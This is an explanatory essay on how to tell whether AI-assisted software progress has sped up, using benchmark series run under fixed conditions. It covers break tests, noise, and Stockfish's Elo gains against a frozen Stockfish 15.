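# Detecting changes in the rate of AI progress from benchmarks run under fixed conditions

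## What a benchmark series under fixed conditions measures

A benchmark is a standard test for computer programs, such as a set of problems to solve, an opponent to beat, or a model to train as quickly as possible. People estimate how fast a field is progressing by plotting benchmark scores against the date and looking at the slope. But a score can rise without better software if the computer is faster or the testers allow more running time, easier problems, or a weaker opponent.

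In a benchmark series under fixed conditions, testers score successive versions of a program on the same tasks, with the same hardware and time limit. If the test is a contest, each version also faces the same opponent, which is never updated. Only changes to the software can then change the score. Chess engines have such series, and so do optimisation solvers, which firms use for problems such as finding the cheapest production schedule. AI forecasters are interested in these series because AI systems now write and tune software. If that work has sped up progress, a measure of software alone is a sensible place to look for the speedup.

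Suppose a firm sells a program that plans delivery routes. The 2020 version needed 120 seconds to plan a day's routes on a 2020 computer, and the 2025 version needs 20 seconds on a 2025 computer. The program is six times faster, but the firm can't tell from these two figures how much of the gain came from better software. So it runs the 2020 version on the 2025 computer, which takes 40 seconds. The new computer accounts for a factor of three (120 to 40) and the new software for a factor of two (40 to 20). If the firm also runs the versions in between on the 2025 computer, it has a fixed-condition series with one point a year.

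### Level, rate and scale

The level is the score of a single version. The rate of progress is the slope of the score against time, and acceleration is a rise in that slope. A program can set a new best every year without acceleration. A rate change is a real change in the slope, upward or downward. A series break is a jump or bend in the scores that occurs because the testers changed how they measure, while the programs improve as before.

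All of this depends on the scale. Here is the invented firm's series, in which the program gets about 15% faster every year:

| Version | Seconds per plan | Plans per hour | log₁₀ of plans per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40.0 | 90 | 1.954 |
| 2021 | 34.8 | 103 | 2.014 |
| 2022 | 30.3 | 119 | 2.075 |
| 2023 | 26.4 | 136 | 2.135 |
| 2024 | 23.0 | 157 | 2.195 |
| 2025 | 20.0 | 180 | 2.255 |

A constant percentage gain in speed can look like a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on the unit. Measured in seconds, progress seems to slow: the 2021 version saved 5.2 seconds and the 2025 version only 3.0. Measured in plans per hour, it seems to accelerate, from 13 extra plans in the first year to 23 in the last. Only the logarithm of speed rises by the same amount with each version. If speed grows as s(t) = s₀e^(gt), then ln s(t) = ln s₀ + gt, which is a straight line with slope g.

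Acceleration on a log scale is a demanding claim because the percentage gain itself has to grow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of language models, takes the logarithm of one of its metrics before fitting trends, so an exponential curve through the logged values corresponds to double-exponential growth on the original scale.

No single scale is right in general. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, holds that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. Her example is machine translation, where gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk, but one more point at 90% arguably makes a translation much more useful than one more point at 30% does. To judge whether self-improving software would take off exponentially, she suggests measuring the output on the same scale as the inputs. In practice it is enough to state the scale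 and keep to it, since changing the scale partway through an argument can produce an apparent acceleration.

### What has to stay fixed

Six things can move a score while the software stands still, and each can cause its own series break:

- A faster machine lifts every program at once, as in 2008, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) moved its rating list to new computers and the average program, by Grace's account, gained 120 points.
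- A longer time limit turns some failures into successes, so the number of solved problems jumps although nobody has improved a program.
- A new task set shifts all the scores by however much easier or harder the new tasks are, and it can bend the slope as well if programmers tuned their later versions to one of the sets.
- A new opponent resets the zero point, so that when Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) gives way to a newer page with Stockfish 15 in place of Stockfish 14 as the baseline, a reader cannot join the two sets of scores end to end.
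- A new scoring rule can create a bend or iron one out: Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, followed researchers who had posted preprints before 2020 and found a stark rise in papers per year when every named author got full credit, but a nearly flat line when co-authors shared it.
- A change in who takes part moves the best score when the leader withdraws, and the average whenever weak entrants join.

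Some of these breaks are easy to spot. If every program on the list jumps on the day the hardware changes, the hardware is almost certainly the cause. A bend is harder to interpret, because a gradual change in the tasks or the entrants looks much like a gradual change in the rate of progress.

Keeping the tasks fixed also has a drawback, since programmers can tune their work to problems they already know. Grace checked for this in competitions for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The organisers publish their problems, and some return in later contests, while the randomly generated ones are new each time. If tuning to known problems drove the gains, solvers should have improved more on the returning problems. They improved more on the random ones, and Grace concluded that the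 effect was probably small. This is reassuring for SAT, but it is little evidence about a benchmark that every team in a field works to improve on every day.

### Reruns, records and league tables

Three sorts of series go by the name of "progress over time", and they differ in how a version gets onto the chart.

In a rerun series, the tester scores every version, including those that changed nothing. The website Next Chess Move, for example, runs 20,000 games of each development build of the chess engine Stockfish against Stockfish 15. Its page *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* reports that one build from September 2023 led by 56.2 Elo points, give or take 2.3, with the games divided among five computers of nearly equal speed (Elo is a logarithmic measure of relative strength). A rerun series can also go down, which is useful because it shows when a build is worse.

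A running record keeps only the best result so far, so it can never get worse. In training speedruns, for example, competitors try to train a small model to a set standard in the least time on given hardware, and the chart changes only when somebody beats the record. A year without a new record may mean that the task is near its limit, or that few people have been trying. The apparent rate of progress also depends on when results are submitted. Epoch AI, which tracks the best language model to date, warns that more frequent releases alone can look like faster progress, and one version of its analysis interpolates between records to guard against this.

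A league table rates the programs entered in it, usually from their results against one another, so a program's rating can change even if the program has not. Grace found that, apart from one large jump, the top rating on the SSDF's list fell about as often as it rose between 2007 and 2012. These falls make little sense as a measure of the best chess program available, because the older programs could still be used. League tables are useful for choosing a program to buy this year, but reruns under fixed conditions are much better for measuring the rate of progress over ten years.

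### Grace's six domains

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware when it announced Katja Grace's 2013 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. A benchmark series run under fixed conditions measures this kind of progress. Grace wrote the study at MIRI, which wanted to know about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems able to improve their own software might set off a rapid feedback loop. If minds become software, the speed at which existing software improves is at least a first clue to how fast such a loop could run.

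Most of the data that Grace could find fell short of that. She gathered competition results, rating lists, vendors' slides and published records for SAT solvers, game-playing programs (chess and Go), physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, operations research and machine learning. These were her main estimates as of 2013:

| Domain | Rate of progress | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
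| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Same machines in 2007 and 2009, new ones in 2011 |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | Roughly half, with very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year over three decades | Around half |
| Physics simulations | Varied, in examples picked to show gains | Roughly half |
| Factoring | About 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | Unclear: computing effort rose ten-thousandfold |
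| Mixed-integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | Apparently none, in one vendor's rerun of old versions |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | No general split |

Where no rerun existed, Grace estimated software's contribution by subtracting the estimated contribution of faster computers from overall progress. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore produces an equal error in the software estimate. In chess, Grace calculated from the SSDF's hardware change that doubling processor speed was worth between 0 and 30 Elo points, but she also cited a rule of thumb from chess forums that put it at 60. If processors doubled in speed every two years, software would account for 35 to 50 of the total 50 points a year on her estimate, and 20 on the forums'. That uncertainty is too large to detect a modest change in the software rate.

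She found overall that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that improvement was mostly incremental, "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Progress was less smooth over shorter periods and on individual problems. Chess had progressed smoothly since the 1960s, but nearly all the gain after 2006 came in one jump, around the release of the engine Rybka 3 in 2008. Some releases of mixed-integer solvers brought more than five times as much progress as others. Over two years, the time needed to solve individual SAT problems fell by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all of it. The curves were smooth because they averaged over many problems or many years, so two years of data on one series can't be expected to look as smooth.

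Grace also found an apparent acceleration in the SAT competitions. For 189 problems that came up in two consecutive contests, solving times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. (The average over both periods, 19%, is slightly above the range in her own summary.) The organisers had switched computers for 2011, to a chip with a slower clock but much more memory. The later batch of problems also contained more slow ones, and solving times tend to improve more on slow problems. Grace thought the hardware difference was too small to explain the gap, and she found faster improvement in every band of difficulty, but the mix of problems had shifted within the bands too. With only two intervals and two changes of conditions, the data could not show whether the rate of progress had changed.

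She also worried that writers tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, and that people tend to work on whatever they measure. Both tendencies made her rates more likely to be too high than too low. One commenter under MIRI's announcement supposed that she had chosen the domains mainly because their data was easy to get, "so as to start under the streetlight".

Among her suggestions for further work was to get hold of historical algorithms and run them on modern hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this and more, since they also ran modern solvers on an old computer. They took three solvers from between 1996 and 2003 and three from 2016 and 2019, and gave each of them 200 problems, with 900 seconds per problem, on a Pentium III machine of 1999 and on a Xeon machine of 2019. Averaged over the three solvers in each group,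 the numbers of problems solved were:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The old solvers solved 27 more problems on a computer two decades newer, and solvers two decades newer solved 41 more than the old ones on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The two gains add up to 68, but the new solvers on the new computer solved 138 more problems than the old solvers on the old computer. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when the new solvers run on the new computer. The software gain is 41 problems on the old machine and 111 on the new one, so a fixed-condition series measures software progress only as it appears on the machine the testers chose. The new solvers are also close to the maximum of 200 problems, so if the test continued for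 another ten years, scores would level off however much the solvers improved.

The experiment was also hard work. Fichte and colleagues compared the search for twenty-year-old code to digging through a burnt library. The source code of one solver seems to be lost, and another would not run on any recent version of Linux. This difficulty alone makes a series that somebody maintains year by year valuable.

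### The question in 2026

Grace had little data on effort, so she assumed that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a few years. A sudden change in the rate of progress would then point to some other cause. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush apply the same reasoning to AI in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They look for changes of slope in public records of discovery, with January 2026 as a possible breakpoint. Their seven series on algorithms and optimisation, including Stockfish and the Gurobi solver, show no clear acceleration.

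Evidence from inside an AI company points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on material that Anthropic redacted from the public version. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Such estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the rate of progress, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. The threshold is overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI and not because of more computing power.

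The estimate for Anthropic, however, concerns the capabilities of successive AI models, and no one holds the hardware or training budget constant between models. If AI now does a large share of the work of improving software, does the slope also steepen on benchmarks where only the software can change the score?

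## How to test whether the slope has changed

Benchmark scores never lie exactly on a line, so a steep final year in a series may reflect a faster rate of progress or just chance. The usual way to tell is to fit two models to the same scores and see how much better the more flexible one fits.

In the straight-line model, the score y at time t is

y = a + bt + e

where a is the starting level, b is the rate of progress, and e is the error, which covers everything that keeps a score off the line. The two-segment model cuts the series at a date k and gives each part its own line:

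y = a₁ + b₁t + e, up to date k
y = a₂ + b₂t + e, after date k

The rate change is b₂ − b₁. The two lines don't have to meet at k, so the model also allows for a jump in level, such as one caused by a new computer. A tester who is sure the level didn't jump can force the lines to meet by fitting y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − k) + e, where c is the rate change. This gives a more precise estimate from a short record, but if the level did jump, part of the jump will appear as a change in slope.

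Both models are fitted by least squares, which means choosing the lines that make the sum of the squared gaps between scores and line (the residuals) as small as possible. Call this sum S₀ for one line and S(k) for two lines cut at k. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they could both copy it, so a smaller sum proves nothing by itself. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow introduced in 1960, compares the improvement with the misfit that remains:

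F(k) = [(S₀ − S(k)) / 2] / [S(k) / (n − 4)]

Here n is the number of scores, 2 is the number of extra parameters the second line needs, and 4 is the total for both lines. If the trend never changed and the errors are independent, F is usually close to 1, and with 24 scores it exceeds 3.5 by chance only 5% of the time. A large F can come from a jump in level as well as from a change in slope, so the tester also has to compare the difference in slopes, b₂ − b₁, with its margin of error.

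### Known and unknown dates

The Chow test assumes that the tester knew the date k before looking at the scores. Hansen (1992) explains that a researcher who plots the data, sees a bend and tests for a break there has picked the date most likely to look like a break, so the usual threshold no longer applies. Choosing a date from history can cause the same problem. People believe that the oil shock of 1974 slowed economic growth in many countries, but they believe it because they saw growth slow afterwards. Hansen therefore argues that conventional theory can't be used to test whether the shock had an effect.

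The alternative is to search for the break date openly, by calculating F at every candidate date and keeping the largest value, which statisticians call sup-F. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but few people used it for three decades because nobody had worked out how large the largest F gets by chance. Standard theory fails here because a break date has no meaning if there was no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) supplied the theory for a wide class of models.

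The scan needs a stricter threshold because it tests many dates, which makes a large F statistic more likely to appear by chance. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, tests whether the link between interest rates and American economic growth changed between 1962 and 2012. Three coefficients could change in that model. The 5% threshold for F would be about 2.6 for a single date chosen in advance, but it is 4.71 for a scan over the middle 70% of the dates. The largest F is 6.65, at the end of 1980, which exceeds both thresholds. An F of 4 would have been significant only if the date had been chosen in advance.

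The scan also has to leave out dates near the ends, where one of the two lines would have too few scores. The manual page for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics package Stata, cites Andrews's recommendation to leave out 15% at each end when there is no better guide. In a four-year series, that excludes the last seven months. The scan can't date a break to those months, so anyone who suspects one there has to name the date and use the ordinary test.

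Published thresholds hold for long series. With only a dozen or two scores, the tester can build a threshold from the data:

1. Fit one straight line to the real scores and keep the residuals.
2. Make an artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals to that line, so that its true slope never changes.
3. Run the whole scan on the artificial series and write down its largest F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the artificial value reaches the real one.

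That share is the p-value. It already accounts for the search, because every artificial series goes through the same search as the real one.

### The scan in TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran such a scan on AI models. Their benchmark measures how well a model plans machine-learning experiments. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI model, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. The main score, the compute multiplier, is the processor time that the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time that the model needed. The benchmark fixes the test conditions but not the budgets for training the models.

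Jaffe and Sherburn used 17 models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, each at the frontier when it came out. They took the logarithm of the compute multiplier and tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The F-statistic was largest, at 26.5, for a break on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. They repeated the scan on 3,000 series resampled from the residuals of a single line fitted without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand produced a value that large. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it.

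The same runs also gave a second score, the performance multiplier, which compares the quality of the final result with the expert's and ignores how long it took. Its largest F fell on the same date but was only 7.2, and 12% of the resampled series had a largest F at least that high, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. If they had chosen 11 December in advance, the ordinary Chow test would have given a p-value of about 0.8%. Most of the difference between 0.8% and 12% comes from searching across dates for the largest F. The models had plainly become quicker at reaching a given result, but the evidence that their final results were improving faster was weak.

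A break date found by a scan is an estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the date afresh each time. They got the release date of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and that of GPT-5.4 in 20%, with most of the rest at other nearby releases. Including this uncertainty widened the 95% interval for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0. Elliott and Müller show that the problem can be much worse. An ordinary test of the new slope gives too many false alarms when the date is estimated from the data. In one of their set-ups, the threshold would have to rise from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.9 to hold the false-alarm rate at 5% for breaks of every size.

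TasteVal also had a possible series break, because it measures older and newer models against different anchors and then chains the results together. Jaffe and Sherburn varied the anchors and several other choices, and the change in slope appeared in at least 91% of draws under every variation but one. When they dropped the two newest models, it appeared in 82% of draws, so a fair part of the evidence depends on those two models.

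### How long to wait

Suppose testers score a chess engine about once a month against a frozen opponent. The engine has been gaining 20 Elo points a year, and each score has an independent error of 3 Elo. The testers name a date on which they think progress may have sped up, and they want to know how soon after it they can tell whether it did.

The standard error of a slope, which is the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true one, is the noise in one score divided by the square root of the summed squared time deviations:

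SE(b) = σ / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where σ is the noise, tᵢ is the time of each score, and t̄ is the average of those times. Scores far from the middle of the period count for most, as a long ruler shows a tilt better than a short one.

Six scores spread evenly over half a year fall at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 years. Their distances from the middle are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 years on each side, and the squares of all six distances add up to 0.175. The standard error is therefore 3 / √0.175, or about 7 Elo a year. For twelve scores spread evenly over a full year, the squares add up to 1.18 and the standard error is 2.8. If scores arrive at a steady rate, the sum of squares grows roughly with the cube of the period covered, so doubling the period cuts the standard error almost to a third.

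The earlier slope is uncertain too. The standard error of the rate change combines the two:

SE(b₂ − b₁) = √[SE(b₁)² + SE(b₂)²]

If the testers have 24 scores from the two years before the named date, the earlier slope has a standard error of 1.0. This adds almost nothing to the standard error of the change in slope after half a year, and brings it to 2.9 after a full year. With only one earlier year of scores, the error after a full year would be 3.9, and it could never fall below 2.8 however long the testers waited. Forcing the two lines to meet helps most early on. With two earlier years of scores, it reduces the half-year error from 7.2 to 5.4.

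To be significant at the 5% level, an estimated change has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of exactly that size would be detected only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To be detected 80% of the time, a true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. After six months, that is a change of 20 Elo per year, just enough to detect a doubling of the engine's rate. After a full year, the testers could detect a rise of 8 Elo per year.

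### When improvements accumulate

These waiting times are too short, because the calculation treats every error as measurement noise. If an engine gets lucky in its games and scores 3 Elo too high one month, that luck doesn't affect the next month's score. But programmers also have good and bad months, and their improvements stay in the engine. An unusually good patch in March raises the score in every later month. This process noise makes successive scores dependent on one another.

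Now suppose the testers measure the same engine perfectly, but between scores it gains its usual amount plus a random step, up or down, with a typical size of 3 Elo. Twelve scores have eleven steps between them, and the typical size of the sum of independent steps grows with the square root of their number. After a year, the engine is therefore typically 3 × √11, or 9.9 Elo, away from where its underlying rate would have put it. This makes the standard error of the yearly rate 9.9 Elo instead of 2.8. The error is 13.4 Elo after half a year and still 7.2 after two years, so the testers have to wait about four times as long to halve it.

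The next table gives both cases, again with 24 scores from the two years before the named date. "Smallest change" means the smallest true change in the rate that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. All figures are in Elo per year.

| Time since the named date | Independent errors: standard error | Independent errors: smallest change | Random steps: standard error | Random steps: smallest change |
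|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 7.2 | 20 | 15.2 | 43 |
| One year | 2.9 | 8 | 12.3 | 34 |
| Two years | 1.4 | 4 | 10.2 | 28 |

Under random steps, testers who wait a year have only about a 37% chance of detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 Elo a year. That chance never quite reaches 80%, however long they wait, because they can estimate the old rate from two years of earlier scores only to within 7.2 Elo a year.

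The scatter around the line does not reveal this. A line fitted to twelve scores with random steps leaves residuals of about 2.9 Elo, so the chart looks like one with 3 Elo of measurement noise. The ordinary formula then gives the slope a standard error of about 2.7, but the true standard error is 10.5. A departure from the old rate that appears to be two standard errors is therefore about half of one, and chance alone produces departures that large more than half the time.

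With a long enough record, testers can distinguish the two kinds of noise by comparing scores over longer and longer intervals. Under measurement noise, the gain between two scores differs from its expected value by about 4.2 Elo, whether they are one step or nine steps apart. Under random steps, it differs by about 3 Elo after one step and 9 after nine. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) lists tests that distinguish such random drift from a trend with a break as one of three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

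If the random steps dominate, the testers should compare the average gain per month before and after the named date, because the monthly gains are independent even though the scores are not. They can also raise the threshold for declaring a change. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) simulated the persistent errors found in temperature records and had to raise the threshold from the usual 1.96 standard errors to between 2.5 and 2.6. Scans can need adjusted thresholds too. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that the thresholds from Andrews's theory perform poorly when the variables in a model are highly persistent, and built thresholds by resampling instead.

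Resampling works only if the residuals in the artificial series depend on one another as they do in the real one. In TasteVal, successive models from one company share data and methods, so if one model lands above the line, its successors probably do too. If Jaffe and Sherburn drew their residuals independently, as their description suggests, their p-values are somewhat too small, but an F of 26.5 is large enough that the result could remain significant after a sizable correction.

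Playing more games per version will reduce the measurement noise but not the process noise. In Grace's chess data, nearly all the gain after 2006 came in one jump, and the data would have been just as irregular if every rating had been based on a million games. Only a longer observation period or more series can reduce the error from process noise. Averaging four engines would halve that error if their programmers did not borrow from one another, but in open-source software they often do.

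### A smooth curve also fails the test

A significant break, even in a properly conducted test, does not prove that something happened on the reported date. Vera-Valdés proved in 2026 that if the true trend curves smoothly upward, a break test with enough data will reject the single straight line and report a break date, even though nothing happened on that date or any other.

The proof depends on how much adding a second line reduces the squared misfit. If the true trend is straight, the second line fits only noise, and the share of the misfit it removes shrinks towards zero as the series grows, so F stays bounded. If the trend keeps getting steeper, a line through the later part is steeper than a line through the earlier part wherever the tester splits the series. The second line then always removes at least some fixed share of the misfit, so F grows without limit as scores are added. The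 theorem applies to trends that follow t·log(t), which curves very gently, or any power of t greater than one.

A scan that looks for the best place to split the data between two lines can find a break even when progress accelerates smoothly. For example, let the score be t² for t between 0 and 1, with no noise. The rate of progress rises steadily, but the best line through the first half has a slope of 0.5 and the best line through the second half has a slope of 1.5, so the rate seems to triple at the midpoint. These two lines remove 15/16 of the squared misfit of a single line. If the scores are evenly spaced, the scan would put the break at the midpoint. With ten years of such data, the break would appear at year five, and four more years of the same curve would move it to year seven. A real break should stay roughly where it was as new scores arrive, so rerunning the scan later is a useful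 check.

Whether the rate rose in a single break or along a smooth curve matters for forecasts, because after a break progress continues at the new, constant rate, while on a curve the rate keeps rising. It also matters for explanations, because a break date near the release of some AI tool looks like evidence that the tool caused the change. TasteVal's scan compares two lines with one line, so it gives good evidence that the growth rate of the compute multiplier rose, but much weaker evidence that it rose in one step in December 2025. The single line's residuals were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which would also happen if the trend were a smooth curve. Analysts can compare the two shapes by checking how well each one predicts scores held back from the fit, but the shapes are hard to tell apart with seventeen points.

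Vera-Valdés checks for curvature directly, which avoids the need to choose a break date. One version adds a t² term to the straight line and tests whether its coefficient is above zero, and another adds a t·log(t) term. A positive result means the rate has risen over the period.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

Testers who name the date before they see the scores can use the ordinary threshold, and so detect smaller changes than a scan across dates can. The date has to come from outside the series, such as the day the developers first let an AI system write patches. January 2026, the breakpoint in METR's note on discoveries, qualifies only if the choice wasn't prompted by an apparent bend in one of the series.

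Naming the wrong date can make the increase look smaller than it is. Suppose the testers name 1 January but the rate really rises on 1 July. At the end of the year, a line fitted to all the scores since January shows only about half of the true increase in the rate. By the end of the following year, it shows 84%. New tools take time to affect a program, so the testers should expect to underestimate the increase somewhat and allow for this when planning how long to wait.

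Analysts also need to decide how often they will run the test. Someone who reruns it every month and stops at the first significant result is searching over end dates, which is as bad as searching over break dates. Vera-Valdés tested global temperature records at 432 successive end points. At the ordinary significance threshold, the GISTEMP record, one of five in the study, showed acceleration from March 2016 onwards. After a correction for repeated testing, the acceleration was not significant until September 2023.

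A result of "no acceleration detected" is hard to interpret without knowing the smallest change the test could have detected. Elliott and Müller point out that a formal test may detect an economically important break less than 25% of the time. The smallest detectable change also depends on what the testers assume about noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, reports that its method detected a simulated doubling in the growth rate of AI capabilities about three months after it began, but the simulated trend consisted of two exactly straight segments.

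Suppose the chess testers wait a year under random steps and estimate that the rate has risen by 5 Elo a year, with a standard error of 12.3. The change is not significant, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 19 Elo a year to a rise of 29. The engine had been gaining 20 Elo a year, so the scores are compatible with progress that has almost stopped and with progress that has more than doubled. They therefore don't show that AI has made no difference to chess engines.

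## Stockfish against a frozen opponent

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers improve in public, one small patch at a time. Every accepted patch produces a new development build, which Next Chess Move tests in 20,000-game matches against Stockfish 15, released in April 2022. Under the match settings that Next Chess Move (2025) lists for a build of 2 September 2025, little except the software can change the score. Each engine has 30 seconds for the whole game plus 0.3 seconds per move, and runs on eight processor threads. The starting positions are drawn at random from one file. An engine resigns when its own evaluation has put it at least six pawns behind for three moves in a row. The match program declares a draw if, after move 34, both engines evaluate the position as level for eight moves.

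The hardware has stayed the same too. One of Next Chess Move's five computers had a baseline speed of 572,186 positions a second when the site tested a build of 22 September 2023, and 573,649 in September 2026.

There are small exceptions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230922-1715* (2023) lists no games for a patch whose author marked it as making no functional change, although it sped the engine up by as much as 17% on some processors. The developers added another patch eleven minutes later, and the games for that build cover both, so the series still includes the speedup. The patch in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) changed only the scale Stockfish uses to display its evaluation of a position. An advantage that used to appear as 0.78 pawns now appears as 1.00, so newer builds resign at what used to be 4.7 pawns behind. Engines almost never save such positions,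 so the effect on the score should be tiny.

### METR's reading of the series

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a version of the August 2026 note on discoveries, uses these tests for its Stockfish chart. METR estimates that Stockfish gained about 675 Elo between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, and sees "no sign of acceleration". AI agents collected the data and did the analysis, which METR audited as best it could. METR calls its observations "very loose" and gives no margin of error for the slope.

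METR also looked for AI contributions to Stockfish's code. The developers credit a language model in only one accepted patch, from July 2026, which made the engine 0.6% faster. By a rule of thumb that Grace took from chess forums, doubling the speed adds 60 Elo, so this patch is worth about half a point, which Stockfish gains every four days at a rate of 50 Elo a year.

### From a score to an Elo difference

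The Elo system links the strength of two players to the share of the points that each can expect, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If one player is D points stronger, the expected share is

s = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means ten points scored for every one conceded. Testers know the share and want the lead, so they turn the formula round:

D = 400 · log₁₀[s / (1 − s)]

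Next Chess Move had played only 500 games with the build of 1 September 2026. The build won 223, drew 234 and lost 43. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 340 points out of 500, or 68%. The ratio of points scored to points conceded is 0.68/0.32 = 2.125. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 0.327, and multiplying it by 400 gives 131 Elo, with a 95% margin of error of ±12.8 Elo.

The site plays the games in pairs, which narrows the margin. Engines this strong draw nearly all their games from an even starting position, so the site uses openings that give White a clear advantage. It plays each opening twice with the colours reversed, so the advantage helps both engines equally and much of the luck cancels within the pair. A formula that treats the 500 games as independent gives a margin of 22 Elo, so pairing improves precision as much as tripling the number of games would.

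Testers can also score each pair of games as a unit. A pair counts as a win if the build takes more than one of the two points, a draw if it takes exactly one, and a loss otherwise. The 500 games of September 2026 form 250 pairs, of which the build won 182, drew 63 and lost 5. Its score is therefore 213.5 out of 250, or 85.4%, which the same formula converts to +307 Elo.

Both figures describe the same 500 games. A typical won pair is a win with White and a draw with Black, which scores 75% on the standard scale and 100% on the pair scale. A "50-point gain" in Stockfish therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which scale was used.

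### Slopes on two scales

The September 2023 build led Stockfish 15 by 56.2 Elo on the standard scale and 114.5 on the pair scale. Stockfish 15, the zero point of both scales, came out 1.43 years earlier, so the engine gained 39 Elo a year on the standard scale and 80 on the pair scale. From September 2023 until the partial run of September 2026, it gained 25 and 65 a year. Progress seems to have slowed by 35% on the standard scale and 18% on the pair scale.

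Five hundred games are a weak basis for this, however. In the 2023 test, the results of single blocks of about 500 games ranged from +38 to +79, although the same build played them all. Next Chess Move (2026) completed a full test for a build of 6 June 2026. Its 42 blocks add up to 9,019 wins, 1,549 losses and 9,432 draws. These are the four tests together, with margins for the June build worked out from its pairs:

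| Build | Games | Share of points | Standard Elo | Pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2023 | 20,000 | 58.0% | +56.2 ± 2.3 | +114.5 ± 4.8 |
| 2 September 2025 | 20,000 | 64.8% | +106.1 ± 2.1 | +232.4 ± 5.7 |
| 6 June 2026 | 20,000 | 68.7% | +136.4 ± 1.9 | +322.5 ± 6.8 |
| 1 September 2026 | 500 | 68.0% | +130.9 ± 12.8 | +306.8 ± 43.5 |

With the June build as the end point, the slope after September 2023 is 30 Elo a year on the standard scale and 77 on the pair scale. The slope has still fallen by a quarter on the standard scale, but by only 4% on the pair scale.

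The test of September 2025 splits the later period in two, and the picture changes again:

| Period | Standard Elo per year | Pair Elo per year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to September 2023 | 39 | 80 |
| September 2023 to September 2025 | 26 | 61 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 40 | 119 |

Stockfish's improvement slowed for two years and then sped up on both scales. On the standard scale it only returned to its earlier rate, but on the pair scale it was about 50% faster than in any earlier period in this table. The rate on the standard scale rose by 14 Elo a year after September 2025, with a margin of about 5, so measurement noise can't explain the rise. But the period lasted only nine months, and the partial run doesn't support a lasting rise. From September 2025 to September 2026, the gain is 25 ± 13 Elo, which matches the old rate.

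### Why draws compress the scale

The two scales disagree because the standard one has a practical ceiling. In the full tests, each build played 10,000 pairs against Stockfish 15, with these results:

| Build | Lost pairs | Even pairs | Won 1½–½ | Won 2–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 956 | 4,907 | 4,101 | 36 |
| September 2025 | 312 | 3,534 | 6,068 | 86 |
| June 2026 | 92 | 2,518 | 7,218 | 172 |

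Stockfish has improved mainly by turning even pairs into narrow wins. It rarely wins a pair 2–0, because that requires winning with Black from a position that favours White. If it won every pair by 1½–½, it would score 75%, or +191 Elo. Beyond that, the standard Elo scale would not show further improvement unless Stockfish began to win with Black.

The effect begins long before the ceiling. An improvement that turned half of the remaining even pairs into narrow wins would have added 45 Elo to the 2023 build on the standard scale, but would add only 26 to the June 2026 build. On the pair scale, it would have added 107 points to the earlier build and would add 121 to the later one.

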